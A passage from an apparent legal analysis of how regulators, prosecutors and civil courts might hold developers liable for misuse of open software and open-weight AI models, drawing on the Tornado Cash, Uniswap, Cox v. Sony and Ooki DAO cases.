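The firm would have other duties in Europe if it sold a legal assistant built on the model, because the AI Act has separate rules for finished AI systems. The company would normally remain responsible for the model itself unless it had explicitly excluded distribution in the EU, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The hobbyist renamed the model but did not develop it and was not the first to offer it.

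Suppose a criminal strips the safeguards from the hobbyist's copy and uses it to make a chemical weapon that injures 60 people. The hobbyist and the firm do not have to report anything. The company must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" one of its frontier models, so its duty depends on whether a copy that three other parties have handled is still its model.

When Hochul signed the first version of RAISE, she announced an agreement with lawmakers that a report about a model "modified by an unaffiliated third party" could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The rewritten act does not say this, though a developer could presumably still explain in its report what it does not know. In New York, the 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when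 the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it. A developer that cannot see who uses its released model may learn of an attack from the news, so the 72 hours may not start until then.

Reporting an incident is not an admission of fault. An early New York State Senate draft of the RAISE Act would have counted harm by an "intervening human actor" against a developer only if the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. Lawmakers dropped that test, but the Act still allows a large developer to argue that someone else was responsible.

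The company's more important duty is to assess the model before release. Publishing weights deploys a model for others to modify as well as use, so a serious assessment should cover what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. None of the state laws explicitly requires this, and a company could publish a framework that hardly mentions it.

### Filing a form or asking permission

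Under the state laws and the AI Act, a developer that completes the required paperwork can publish a model without prior approval. Some lawmakers want stricter rules. Nobel and colleagues warn in their later article that licensing and certification schemes could in practice rule out open releases of some frontier models. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have imposed continuing duties after release that a developer could not carry out on other people's copies.

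Members of Congress had made three major AI proposals by early December 2026, but none had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others.

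An approval requirement would burden open models more than hosted ones, even if the rules were identical. A regulator can reverse its approval of a hosted model, but approval of open weights is practically final once they are released, so a careful official would demand more evidence and refuse more often. That caution would be reasonable for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but it would also block models that would have done no harm.

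A duty that starts with training or release is easier to enforce than Section 1960. The government has to establish how much computing power the developer used, how much revenue it had and whether it made the model available. It does not have to prove that the developer controlled anything or knew about any criminal, the questions that have kept Storm's case going for years. It can also act before the model is published, while an order can still make a difference.

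The drawback is that everyone above the threshold has to comply, including developers whose models never hurt anybody. The threshold is also rough. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Publishing a framework and undergoing an annual audit seem a modest burden for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue. But if weights are speech, requiring approval before release resembles a prior restraint, in which the government decides in advance what someone may publish. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints.

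## Prosecuting developers for what users did

A prosecutor who wants to punish a developer for a user's crime has to show that the developer took part in it, whereas laws like California's SB 53 apply to a developer even if nobody misuses the model. American prosecutors charged Roman Storm with conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions, and his jury deadlocked on both counts. Dutch prosecutors charged his colleague Alexey Pertsev with money laundering and won a sentence of more than five years.

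### Knowing about a crime and joining it

A conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime. The agreement doesn't have to be written or even spoken, and a jury may infer it from how they behaved. But each person must know what the plan is and join it intending to help it succeed.

Two Supreme Court decisions from the 1940s show when supplying criminals makes the seller part of their conspiracy. The defendants in *United States v. Falcone* (1940) had sold sugar, yeast and cans to people who ran illegal stills. The Court held that knowing what the buyers did with the goods did not make the sellers members of the distillers' conspiracy. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a mail-order company had spent years selling a small-town doctor far more morphine than any legitimate practice could use. It offered bulk discounts and carried on after federal officials warned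 it about its customers. The Court upheld the company's conviction because morphine was a restricted drug and the company had encouraged sales that made sense only if the doctor was breaking the law.

A mixer falls somewhere between sugar and morphine. Storm's lawyers stressed that he had no agreement with any thief, but this defense is weaker than it sounds because prosecutors alleged that the founders had agreed with each other. Two people who agree to launder money for strangers are conspirators even if they never speak to the strangers. The harder task was to show that the founders had agreed to launder money, not just to run a privacy service that they knew launderers would also use.

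### The two counts that divided Storm's jury

The federal money laundering statute covers people who know that money comes from some crime and that a transaction is meant, at least partly, to hide its source or owner. Tornado Cash hid the source of all its users' money, so the dispute was over what Storm knew and had agreed to. The sanctions count rested on IEEPA, which makes it a crime to violate sanctions willfully, meaning with knowledge that the conduct is unlawful. Prosecutors said Storm and his colleagues had conspired to provide a service to the Lazarus Group. Each count carries up to 20 years in prison.

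Judge Failla let both counts go to trial in September 2024. According to CoinDesk's *Tornado Cash Dev Roman Storm's Criminal Case Will Proceed to Trial* (2024), she said she could not simply accept that the government was prosecuting Storm "merely for writing code", but that a jury that believed this would acquit him. She also held that a money launderer need not know the specifics of the underlying crime. A launderer must still know that the money is dirty, even without knowing which exchange it was stolen from, so CoinDesk went too far in taking her ruling to mean that Storm's knowledge of criminal uses didn't matter.

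On the sanctions count, Storm relied on the Berman Amendment, IEEPA's exception for informational materials. OFAC's regulations define such materials more narrowly than the statute does, in an attempt to exclude software, and Failla followed the regulations. Coin Center complained that on the money transmitting count she instead followed the statute and set the regulations aside, and that both choices hurt Storm. Her approach was inconsistent, and developers who hope the Berman Amendment protects the release of model weights would have a much weaker defense if other judges adopt OFAC's definition.

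According to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025), neither side at trial disputed that Storm had laundered nothing himself, that he had learned criminals were using the mixer, or that some of its users were honest. Prosecutors argued that he kept running and promoting the service anyway, and even embraced its reputation as a laundering machine. The defense compared the service to a VPN or a hammer.

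Some of the government's evidence was weak. Thieves took roughly $200 million from the exchange BitMart in 2021, and BitMart's lawyer asked Storm to help recover money that had gone through the mixer. Storm replied that he couldn't. According to *Acquittal For Storm?*, L33tz's critical account of the April 2026 hearing on Storm's request for an acquittal, prosecutors called this a lie, arguing that he controlled "the Tornado Cash protocol as a whole". But controlling the website would not have let Storm take a deposit out of an immutable pool, so his answer to BitMart was true on that point.

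A government witness, Philip Werlau, testified that Storm could have made the website's users register and kept a private database matching deposits to withdrawals. The defense answered that a mixer that kept such records would be a different product. Before the trial, Failla said that Storm had no legal duty to add identity checks and that she was "troubled by the idea" of convicting him for leaving them out. In their motion for acquittal, which L33tz described in *Roman Storm Files Motion For Acquittal On All Counts*, Storm's lawyers quoted her and argued that "could have" and "should have" are the language of negligence.

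The evidence from spring 2022 was stronger. According to the Dutch judgment against Pertsev, almost $450 million that the Lazarus Group had stolen from the network behind the game Axie Infinity passed through Tornado Cash between April 5 and May 19. The founders announced their sanctions filter on April 15, after discussing the theft among themselves, and the money kept coming for another five weeks. So they knew about a specific sanctioned user and the funds it had stolen, not just that some users were bound to be criminals.

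The jurors deliberated for nearly a week and agreed on one of three counts. Mayer Brown concluded that Storm's argument about lacking control had not persuaded them, but this is a guess and applies only to that count. Some jurors may have accepted the argument on the other two counts, which prosecutors plan to retry in April 2027.

### The Dutch conviction of Alexey Pertsev

The Court of East Brabant (2024) convicted Pertsev of habitual money laundering on May 14, 2024, and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. It found that he and his two co-founders had laundered 535,809 ether, worth about $1.2 billion, from 36 thefts. About a third of this came from the Axie Infinity theft.

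The Dutch judiciary's English summary, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), opens with a figure of over $2 billion. This is the court's wider estimate of $2.2 billion, which includes smaller thefts and thefts that nobody had publicly reported. The conviction covers only $1.2 billion. The judges put the wider sum at almost 30% of all the ether ever deposited in Tornado Cash, which implies total deposits of around $7.5 billion, close to the amount Treasury said had been laundered.

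Pertsev argued that any laundering was the users' doing, and that he could no longer change the tool they used. The court rejected this. It reasoned that under Dutch law a person can conceal where money came from without controlling the money, so it did not matter that users kept custody of their coins. It found that Tornado Cash was more than a tool in the user's hands, because Tornado Cash itself broke the link between deposit and withdrawal. The court held its makers responsible for what it did because it worked exactly as they had designed it. The court did not excuse Pertsev on the ground that the contracts could not be changed, since that too resulted from "conscious choices by the designers". It said that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in a way to do so.

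He also could not shift responsibility to the DAO, which could not alter the pools either. The founders and a few investors had received 30% of the TORN tokens. Few people voted, and the team sometimes made changes without asking the DAO.

The court then considered whether Pertsev had conditional intent, meaning that he consciously accepted a significant chance that the ether came from crime. International bodies had warned about mixers since 2014. Pertsev took part in chats about the thefts, and his phone held messages in which the police and others asked for help. The founders had drafted a standard reply saying that they could do nothing. Meanwhile, they kept improving the service, and in February 2022 they launched the relayer registry, which thieves also used.

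The founders' safeguards did not help Pertsev. One was a "compliance tool" that let users prove where their coins came from, but a thief would not use it. Pertsev admitted knowing beforehand that the sanctions filter would not stop hackers. He also said lawyers had advised the team that FinCEN's rules did not apply to them. The court considered this irrelevant, because someone with no duty to check customers is still forbidden to launder money.

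Judith de Boer, a Dutch defense lawyer who now represents Pertsev in his appeal, criticized the judgment two days later in Hertoghs Advocaten's *Tornado Cash* (2024). She objected that software cannot commit a crime, just as a car doesn't cause an accident but its driver does. She also argued that the judges never matched what Pertsev knew at a given time to what he did, or could have done, about particular deposits. Her first objection is right about the wording, but the judges could have reached the same result by saying that the founders used software to conceal the money. The second is harder to answer for the early thefts, but by 2022 Pertsev knew a great deal and was still working on the website and relayers.

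Pertsev left detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. In mid-2026 the appeal court in 's-Hertogenbosch had still not set a hearing date, and the moderator of a panel with de Boer hoped for one in 2027, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026). De Boer asked the panel whether someone who cannot change the code should answer for its users "in eternity". People still use Tornado Cash. In November 2026 a hacker who had stolen about $270 million began moving tens of millions into it, according to Barrington's *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (2026). The charge against Pertsev covers only the period up to his arrest in August 2022, but the court's argument about design would also apply to later use.

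### Accepting a risk

Dutch and American law differ most in what a developer must have known or intended to be convicted. Suppose a founder suspects that a quarter of the deposits are stolen, regrets it, and carries on because honest users need privacy. A Dutch court could convict the founder for accepting that risk. American prosecutors can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge if someone suspects the truth and takes care not to confirm it, but on a conspiracy charge they must still prove that the founder joined a plan to launder money. The Dutch judges also faulted Pertsev for the lack of safeguards, while Failla worried about convicting Storm for not adding them.

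The Dutch reasoning could threaten developers of open-weight AI, because someone who publishes weights also consciously gives up control, and a court could say that they should have kept the means to stop abuse. A general-purpose model differs from Tornado Cash in that it mostly writes emails and code, whereas Tornado Cash concealed the source of money every time it worked. Dutch law forbids that concealment when the money is stolen. A model fine-tuned to write phishing messages resembles Tornado Cash more closely.

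Much would also depend on how a court measured a "significant chance". If millions of people download a model, at least one of them will almost certainly use it to commit a crime, but the chance that any particular use is criminal may be tiny. In Pertsev's case, the judges looked at the chance that deposited ether was stolen and pointed to a share of almost 30%. Measured the same way, the risk from an ordinary model would probably be far too small to count as significant.

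### Can anyone defraud a program?

A conspiracy charge against a developer requires an underlying crime, and it is uncertain whether some uses of DeFi are crimes. Wire fraud, for example, requires a scheme to get money or property through a false statement that matters to the victim's decision. A smart contract has no beliefs and makes no decisions, so prosecutors have to explain who was deceived and by what statement.

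It is sometimes easy to tell that an input to a machine is a false statement, because people have given the input a meaning and that meaning is untrue. A thief who types a stolen password into a bank's website is telling the bank that the account holder is at the keyboard, because the bank set up its software to treat passwords that way. Similarly, someone who puts a metal slug in a vending machine is passing it off to the owner as a coin.

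Avraham Eisenberg's trades were much harder to fit into this pattern. In October 2022 he took both sides of a large bet on MNGO, the token of the trading protocol Mango Markets, then bought enough MNGO elsewhere to raise its price more than tenfold in under an hour. Mango's software valued his winning position at the new price and let him borrow about $110 million against it, money he did not intend to repay. A jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

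Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three of Eisenberg's convictions in May 2025. The commodities counts failed over venue, the rule that prosecutors must bring a case where some part of the crime took place. DeFi Education Fund's *Rule 29 and Rule 33 Motions* explains that Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and that the ties to New York prosecutors cited, such as a technology vendor in Manhattan, were not enough. Storm's lead lawyer, Brian Klein, also represented Eisenberg and has raised the same objection for Storm.

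Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the government had not proved that he had made a false statement. Prosecutors said that to "borrow" is to promise to repay. But Mango had no rule requiring users to repay or forbidding them to manipulate prices, and its software released money to anyone with enough collateral. The inflated price was also a real one at which people were trading.

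The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno came closer to telling a program something false. In April 2023 they took about $25 million from automated trading bots that made money by trading ahead of other people's orders. The brothers ran validators, computers that add new blocks to Ethereum. A program called a relay kept the contents of each proposed block secret until a validator signed for it. The brothers signed for a block in a form that Ethereum would reject, but the relay revealed the contents anyway, which let them rearrange the trades at the bots' expense. Prosecutors called the signature false, while the defense said the brothers had used predatory bots' own tactics against them. The first jury deadlocked in November 2025, and the brothers were acquitted in November 2026.

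A man accused of taking $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance is trying a similar defense. He told a Manhattan judge that he did nothing malicious with its code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*. But Eisenberg's acquittal would not help someone who stole the keys to another person's wallet, because theft does not require a false statement.

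### Profit and upkeep as proof of intent

At the April 2026 hearing, prosecutor Ben Arad agreed that creating Tornado Cash was not a crime but suggested that maintaining it could be, Crypto Valley Journal reported. "At what point, factually, did criminal liability inhere?" Judge Failla asked, according to L33tz. Arad answered that every step Storm took to further the service was criminal. She replied that Microsoft improves Windows too, and that some criminals presumably enjoy choosing their background colors. She did not think an improvement that helped good and bad users equally could matter.

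Her example shows the problem with the broad version of the government's theory. If knowing about crime makes all later maintenance criminal, the developer of any popular program risks prosecution after the first news report of criminal use. Requiring that the developer profit doesn't narrow the theory much either. The founders' tokens gained value from both honest and dishonest use, just as a hardware shop makes money selling crowbars to both builders and burglars.

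Developers' advocates also overstate their case when they compare Tornado Cash to a hammer. Klein told Failla that at most 15% of the funds were illicit. That is about half the Dutch estimate, probably because the Dutch court counted more thefts, but it is still far higher than the share of hammers used in crimes. A toolmaker also doesn't usually keep serving a customer after learning of a specific robbery he committed.

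Storm could not have stopped the pools, and Klein pointed out that they and the website are still running. This is a good answer to the charge that Storm failed to shut Tornado Cash down, but a poor one to the charge that he kept helping, because a getaway driver is guilty even if the robbers could have escaped without him. Arad's claim about every step is therefore weaker than his narrower argument that Storm could have withdrawn from the operation. But it would be strange to demand withdrawal from someone who was helping only honest users, so prosecutors still need evidence that Storm meant to help dishonest ones.

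The most defensible approach is to ask whether the developer helped criminals it could identify, through something it still controlled. An AI company that sees a customer writing ransomware on its hosted service, and keeps the account open because the customer pays well, behaves much like the morphine seller. If the same company publishes weights and later reads that a gang has used them, it is closer to the people who sold sugar. Releasing a better model the following year would not change that, unless the company designed the improvements for the gang or promoted the model to people like them.

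## Suing authors for harm done with their software or models

Victims can also sue a developer directly. They need less proof than a prosecutor because they only have to show that their claim is more likely true than not, and some civil claims succeed even if the developer never knew about the harm. The developer may also be the only one they can sue, since the person who did the harm is often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. This is roughly why Uniswap Labs spent nearly four years in court over tokens that other people had created.

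### The scam tokens on Uniswap

Anyone can create a token and open a Uniswap pool for it, including scammers. In a "rug pull", the issuer pairs a new token with one of real value, waits for buyers to pay in more of the valuable one, and then withdraws it, leaving the buyers with tokens nobody wants. In a "pump and dump", the issuer talks up its token and sells at the peak. Nessa Risley and several other buyers lost money to such schemes and could not identify the issuers. In 2022 they sued Uniswap Labs, its chief executive Hayden Adams, the Uniswap Foundation and three venture capital firms. They alleged that the defendants knew about the scams and tolerated them for the trading fees.

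The buyers relied first on federal securities law. They asked to cancel their trades under a provision that lets people undo contracts made in violation of the Securities Exchange Act, and claimed that the defendants had sold them unregistered securities. The case, *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc*, went to Judge Failla, who later presided over Storm's trial. She treated it as raising a question no court had faced before, and dismissed the suit in August 2023. According to Croke Fairchild's *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026), she accepted that the losses were real but said any remedy would have to come from Congress.

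Failla distinguished Uniswap's general contracts from the scam tokens. The general contracts work the same way whatever people trade, and nothing in Uniswap's code had malfunctioned. The issuers created the scam tokens, put them into pools and misled the buyers.

The Second Circuit agreed in *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2025). The judges compared the general contracts to a website's user agreement, which a customer accepts once and which does not commit anyone to a particular purchase. A lawful agreement does not become void because somebody makes an unlawful trade under it. The defendants also had not sold the tokens, since the issuers and liquidity providers kept title to whatever they put in a pool. Adams had praised the protocol's safety on social media, but the judges thought his posts were too remote from anyone's decision to buy a scam token. They reasoned that holding the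 defendants liable would be like holding the New York Stock Exchange liable for every fraudulent stock bought there. The comparison is slightly too favorable to Uniswap because, unlike Uniswap, a stock exchange chooses which companies to list.

The judges also wrote that it "defies logic" to hold the drafter of a smart contract liable under the Exchange Act for a third party's misuse. This statement is of limited use to other developers because it concerns only that Act and appears in a summary order, which does not bind later courts.

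The appeals court did send the buyers' state-law claims back to Failla, who dismissed those too on March 2, 2026, this time for good. By then the main claim was that Uniswap had aided the issuers' fraud. Under New York law, the buyers had to show that there was a fraud, that Uniswap actually knew of it, and that Uniswap substantially assisted it.

As evidence that Uniswap knew about the fraud, the buyers pointed to its general warnings about scams and to complaints they had sent after losing their money. Neither showed that Uniswap had known about these particular tokens in time to affect the fraud. The buyers argued that Uniswap had deliberately looked away. The National Law Review's *Token Fraud Decision Sets Limits on Crypto Platform Liability* (2026) explains that, to meet that standard, defendants must have suspected a fact, realized it was probable, and avoided confirming it so they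 could deny it later.

Failla held that running a marketplace where fraud can happen is not the same as assisting the fraud. A bank does not assist every money launderer who has an account, nor WhatsApp every drug dealer who arranges a sale there. Doing nothing counts as assistance only if the defendant meant to help the fraud or recklessly ignored a duty to act.

The buyers also claimed that Uniswap had unjustly enriched itself. That claim failed partly because they had not alleged that anyone collected fees during the period they were suing over, according to Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims Against Creators*. This defense may not work in future cases, because UNI holders voted in December 2025 to turn on the fee switch. Someone who buys a scam token now could at least allege that the holders benefited.

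### What the Supreme Court requires of a helper

Failla's approach fits a series of Supreme Court decisions on secondary liability, or legal responsibility for another person's wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an ISIS gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism statute. The family said the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money.

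All nine justices ruled for the companies. Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) quotes the Court's description of aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. The defendant must also have participated in the act that injured the claimant. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the Court said that helping an enterprise in general was not enough, and the family had not connected the companies to the nightclub attack. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that the ruling was "narrow in important respects".

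Two years later the Court applied the same reasoning to a physical product. Mexico had sued American gunmakers for supplying dealers who sold to traffickers. A federal statute shields gunmakers from most such suits, so Mexico had to show that they had aided unlawful sales. The Court found that they had only been indifferent. Just Security called the burden on Mexico "arguably quite high" for such an early stage of the case. The stage matters because proof of knowledge would usually be in the companies' internal documents, and Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025) points out that both Mexico and the *Taamneh* family lost before they could demand them.

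*Cox v. Sony* (2026) went further, because Cox, an internet provider, knew which customers were breaking the law. Copyright owners had repeatedly reported them for downloading pirated music, and Cox kept serving them. A jury awarded $1 billion, but the Supreme Court reversed on March 25, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court held that a company contributes to its users' infringement only if it encourages the infringement or offers a service "tailored" to it.

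The Court drew both tests from older cases. Sony escaped liability for its Betamax video recorder in 1984 because people could also use it lawfully. The file-sharing company Grokster lost in 2005 because it had tried to attract users of Napster, a program known for piracy. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but complained that the majority had needlessly ruled out other theories of liability, such as ordinary aiding and abetting.

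Storm's lawyers cited *Cox* within days of the decision in seeking his acquittal. *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (The Block, 2026) reports that prosecutors replied partly that Storm had taken no meaningful steps against criminal use. That does little to distinguish the two cases, because Cox also kept serving customers it knew were infringing copyright. A better distinction is that *Cox* concerns a judge-made rule of civil copyright law, whereas Storm was convicted of a criminal conspiracy. Storm hardly needs *Cox*, because under the sugar sellers' case, knowing about a crime is already distinct from joining it.

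A company that publishes model weights is usually less directly connected to the wrongdoing than any of these defendants. Twitter could delete an account, and Cox could cut off a subscriber, once it learned what the user was doing. A company that publishes weights gives all its help at once, often before the user has thought of the crime, so it cannot know about the particular fraud that follows. A general-purpose model also has many lawful uses. A court could easily reach a different result if the company had trained an image model specifically to copy one studio's cartoon characters, because that model could be called tailored to infringement.

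But these cases all concern liability for helping someone else do wrong. *Taamneh* interprets a terrorism statute and *Cox* interprets copyright law, and neither prevents a state court from asking whether the party that released the software or model was itself careless.

### Negligence and defective products

To prove negligence, a claimant must show that the releaser owed them a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. The releaser can be liable without having known about the particular crime if a reasonable developer would have foreseen harm of that general type and taken more care.

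The first difficulty for plaintiffs is showing that the author owed them a duty, because American courts are reluctant to hold one person liable for a stranger's crimes. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gunmakers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, even though such shootings were foreseeable.

To prove causation, the claimant must first show that the harm would not have happened without the release, which is hard if the criminal could have used an equally good model from someone else. The claimant must also show that the criminal's own decision did not break the legal connection between the release and the harm. A deliberate crime usually does break it, unless the risk of that crime is what made the earlier act careless. For example, a building manager who leaves the master key in the lobby cannot put all the blame on the burglar.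 A claimant would say that publishing a model able to write advanced malware is like leaving out the key. The releaser would reply that strangers have thousands of honest uses for a model but few for a master key.

Developers know that users can remove a model's safeguards after release, so they could hardly call the removal unforeseeable. They could still argue that whoever removed the safeguards should be responsible. Hacker and Holweg would also use their comparison of the two versions to decide who pays. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, only the modifier would be liable. If the original does so in a significant number of cases, its provider would be liable, and if both contributed, the victim could recover the whole loss from either. This test works well when someone introduced a mistake with bad training data, but less well when someone removed safeguards, because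 the original would refuse and the modified version would comply, even though the dangerous ability came from the original. Hacker and Holweg partly address this problem by recognizing that a provider may also be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration and misuse.

Product liability avoids some of these arguments because the plaintiff must show that the product was defective, not that its maker was careless. In the United States it is unclear whether weights are a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after readers ate poisonous mushrooms, though it suggested that software might be different. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product claims against the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app, over her son's suicide. Unlike published weights, that app was a hosted service that its maker could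 change at any time. No American court appears to have decided whether published weights are a product, or whether the developer who releases them owes a duty to strangers.

The EU answered the first of these questions in its revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, including AI. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A claimant does not have to prove fault, and in technically complex cases a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. If a defect contributed to the harm, a criminal's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer can still argue that a model was not defective if it did exactly what a criminal asked.

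The directive has two large gaps for victims of open models. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably protects a university that gives weights away but may not protect a company that does so to attract paying customers. It also covers only death and injury, damage to consumers' property, and lost or corrupted consumer data. For anything else, claimants must use each country's tort law, under which they normally have to prove fault. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make this easier but withdrew it.

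### A fraud ring with a fine-tuned model

Suppose a company publishes a general-purpose model. A fraud ring overseas fine-tunes a copy and runs it on its own computers to pose as people's grandchildren in text messages. Three hundred American retirees send the ring $6 million. Nobody can find its members, so the retirees sue the company.

If the company only published the weights, the retirees will probably lose early. Like Uniswap, the company did not know about the particular fraud, so it did not aid it. A negligence claim would fail in most states because courts there rarely compensate strangers for purely financial losses, and because the ring might have done just as well with a different model. European retirees could not use the new directive because it does not cover stolen savings. A prosecutor would have nothing to charge, since the company neither knew of the plan nor agreed to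 it.

The company may also host the model, but this matters only if the ring uses the hosted version. If it does, and a bank sends the company a letter with samples of the messages and the name of the account, the company then knows about a specific fraud, and its own servers are generating the fraudulent messages. The company could cite *Cox*, but that case involved an internet provider, which only carries what its customers send. A court applying ordinary fraud law could well find that the company gave substantial assistance. Retirees who paid after the letter arrived would have a much better claim than those who paid before. German courts already follow a similar rule. In 2013 the country's highest civil court held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions once someone had alerted it to them. An executive who read the letter and kept the account open for the revenue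 could face a charge of aiding wire fraud.

Suppose instead that the ring runs its own copy, but the licence entitles the company to 5% of what commercial users earn. The ring poses as a marketing firm and pays the company $300,000. The retirees could sue for that money as unjust enrichment, since this time the company collected fees. They might also borrow a second copyright doctrine, vicarious liability, which covers someone who profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to stop it. Cox defeated that theory on appeal because its subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they downloaded. A percentage looks more like direct profit, but the company still could not stop a ring running the model on the ring's own computers. Outside copyright, courts also mostly reserve vicarious liability for employers, partners and similar relationships. Accepting the royalty is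 no crime as long as the company believes the marketing story. If it learns where the money comes from and keeps taking it, it risks a money laundering charge, and prosecutors could cite its share as evidence that it had joined the scheme.

A warning from the company's own tests would help the retirees' negligence claim more than their other claims. Suppose that a month before release, the company's testers fine-tuned the model and used it to fool most of their volunteers, and a manager replied that the launch date could not move. The harm would then be plainly foreseeable, and a jury would dislike the manager. But the rule on financial losses would still apply. The aiding claim would be no stronger, because the tests revealed a general danger, not this ring's fraud. American prosecutors would still lack proof of intent. Dutch prosecutors could argue that the company had consciously accepted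 the risk, as the court found Pertsev had.

This rewards companies for not testing, but less than one might expect, because negligence also depends on what a reasonable developer would have found out, and the largest developers are already legally required to assess catastrophic risks.

Finally, if the company advertised on a criminal forum that its model never refuses and writes messages no grandparent can resist, it would have few defenses left. Such an advertisement is the kind of encouragement that led the Supreme Court to rule against Grokster. It also shows that the company wanted its users' frauds to succeed, much as the morphine seller wanted the doctor's illegal trade to continue. The retirees would still have to link the advertisement to this ring, for instance by showing that a member downloaded the model from the forum, because *Taamneh* ties liability to the wrong that injured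 the claimant. Prosecutors could charge the company with aiding wire fraud, or with conspiracy if it had reached an understanding with the ring, and would not have to prove that it knew any victim's name.

The type of harm can matter as much as the conduct of whoever released the model. If the ring had used the model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, neither the American rule on financial losses nor the directive's list of compensable damage would protect the company. The case would then depend on three unsettled questions: whether the company owed a duty of care, whether the model was defective, and whether the ring's crime relieved the company of liability.

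### Who should bear the loss?

The simplest argument for making releasers pay is that victims otherwise often get nothing. Risley and the other plaintiffs never found the people who had cheated them. A releaser also knows far more about its model than any victim does, and it makes the final decision that can keep a dangerous model out of circulation. Liability would also cover smaller developers, which the new state laws mostly leave alone, because, as Hacker and Holweg note, tort duties generally apply whatever a company's size.

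Dries Buytaert, the founder of Drupal, argues on dri.es that responsibility should follow control. Someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal's free software is responsible for the fraud, not the Drupal project. Buytaert would divide responsibility for AI the same way among developers, distributors, product builders and users. This is a good argument against blaming whoever releases a model for everything that happens later, but it does not excuse a reckless release, because Buytaert accepts that developers control testing and the decision to publish. He also compares AI to alcohol, noting that in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. That comparison suits a hosted service, but a company that publishes weights is more like the distiller, who never sees the customer.

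Liability could also deter useful releases, because a company that gives a model away collects very little of the benefit to honest users. If it had to pay for all the harm, it might stop publishing even models that do far more good than harm, and fraud rings would download another model instead. This is a strong argument against liability without fault but a weaker one against liability for negligence, since a careful releaser should owe nothing. But a jury that has just heard about a disaster may find almost any release careless, and even a successful defense can be expensive, as Uniswap's four years in court suggest.

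The case for holding a developer liable is strongest when the developer skipped tests that its competitors run, the model it published gave criminals help they could not easily have found elsewhere, and people were hurt or killed as a result. The case is weak for ordinary fraud, which was common long before language models and which banks and phone companies are better placed to stop.

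## Holding a DAO and its token holders liable

People who bought scam tokens on Uniswap could at least sue Uniswap Labs, a company with staff and lawyers. Many DAOs have no physical address or legal form, and their members may know one another only by blockchain addresses. A regulator or victim who wants to hold such a group responsible must persuade a court that the group exists in law, and then find someone who has to pay. American courts first faced these problems in cases about a small margin-trading protocol called bZx.

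### From bZeroX to Ooki DAO

Starting in 2019, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran bZx through their company, bZeroX LLC. People used it to bet borrowed money on the price of one cryptocurrency against another. A trader who expected ether to rise against DAI, a token worth about a dollar, put up collateral in a smart contract. The contract borrowed DAI from a pool that other users had funded, swapped it for ether and locked the ether away. The trader received a token representing the position, which could gain or lose value several times as fast as ether.

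Ordinary American customers may generally make such bets only on an exchange registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the agency that regulates derivatives. bZeroX never registered, and its website advertised the lack of identity checks. By August 2021, bZeroX had collected about $550,000 in fees, according to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022).

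bZeroX also had far more control than the developers of an immutable contract. It held administrator keys that let it rewrite the code, pause trading and move the money in the contracts. In February 2020, after traders had twice manipulated the protocol and users had lost money, the company used the keys to stop trading and fix the code.

In August 2021 bZeroX gave the keys to a DAO. Kistner had told users on a public call that this would make bZx "future-proof". If regulators demanded compliance, he said, the founders could do nothing "because we've given it all to the community." Holders of the protocol's governance token now made the decisions by voting through a copy of Compound's voting contract. They approved a budget for marketing and legal expenses, and that December they renamed the organization Ooki DAO. Trading, fees and the website continued as before.

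On September 22, 2022, the CFTC (2022) announced that bZeroX and its founders, Bean and Kistner, had agreed to a $250,000 penalty. The agency held the founders liable both because they had controlled the company and because they were members of the DAO that continued its business. It sued the DAO the same day.

### A lawsuit delivered by chat box

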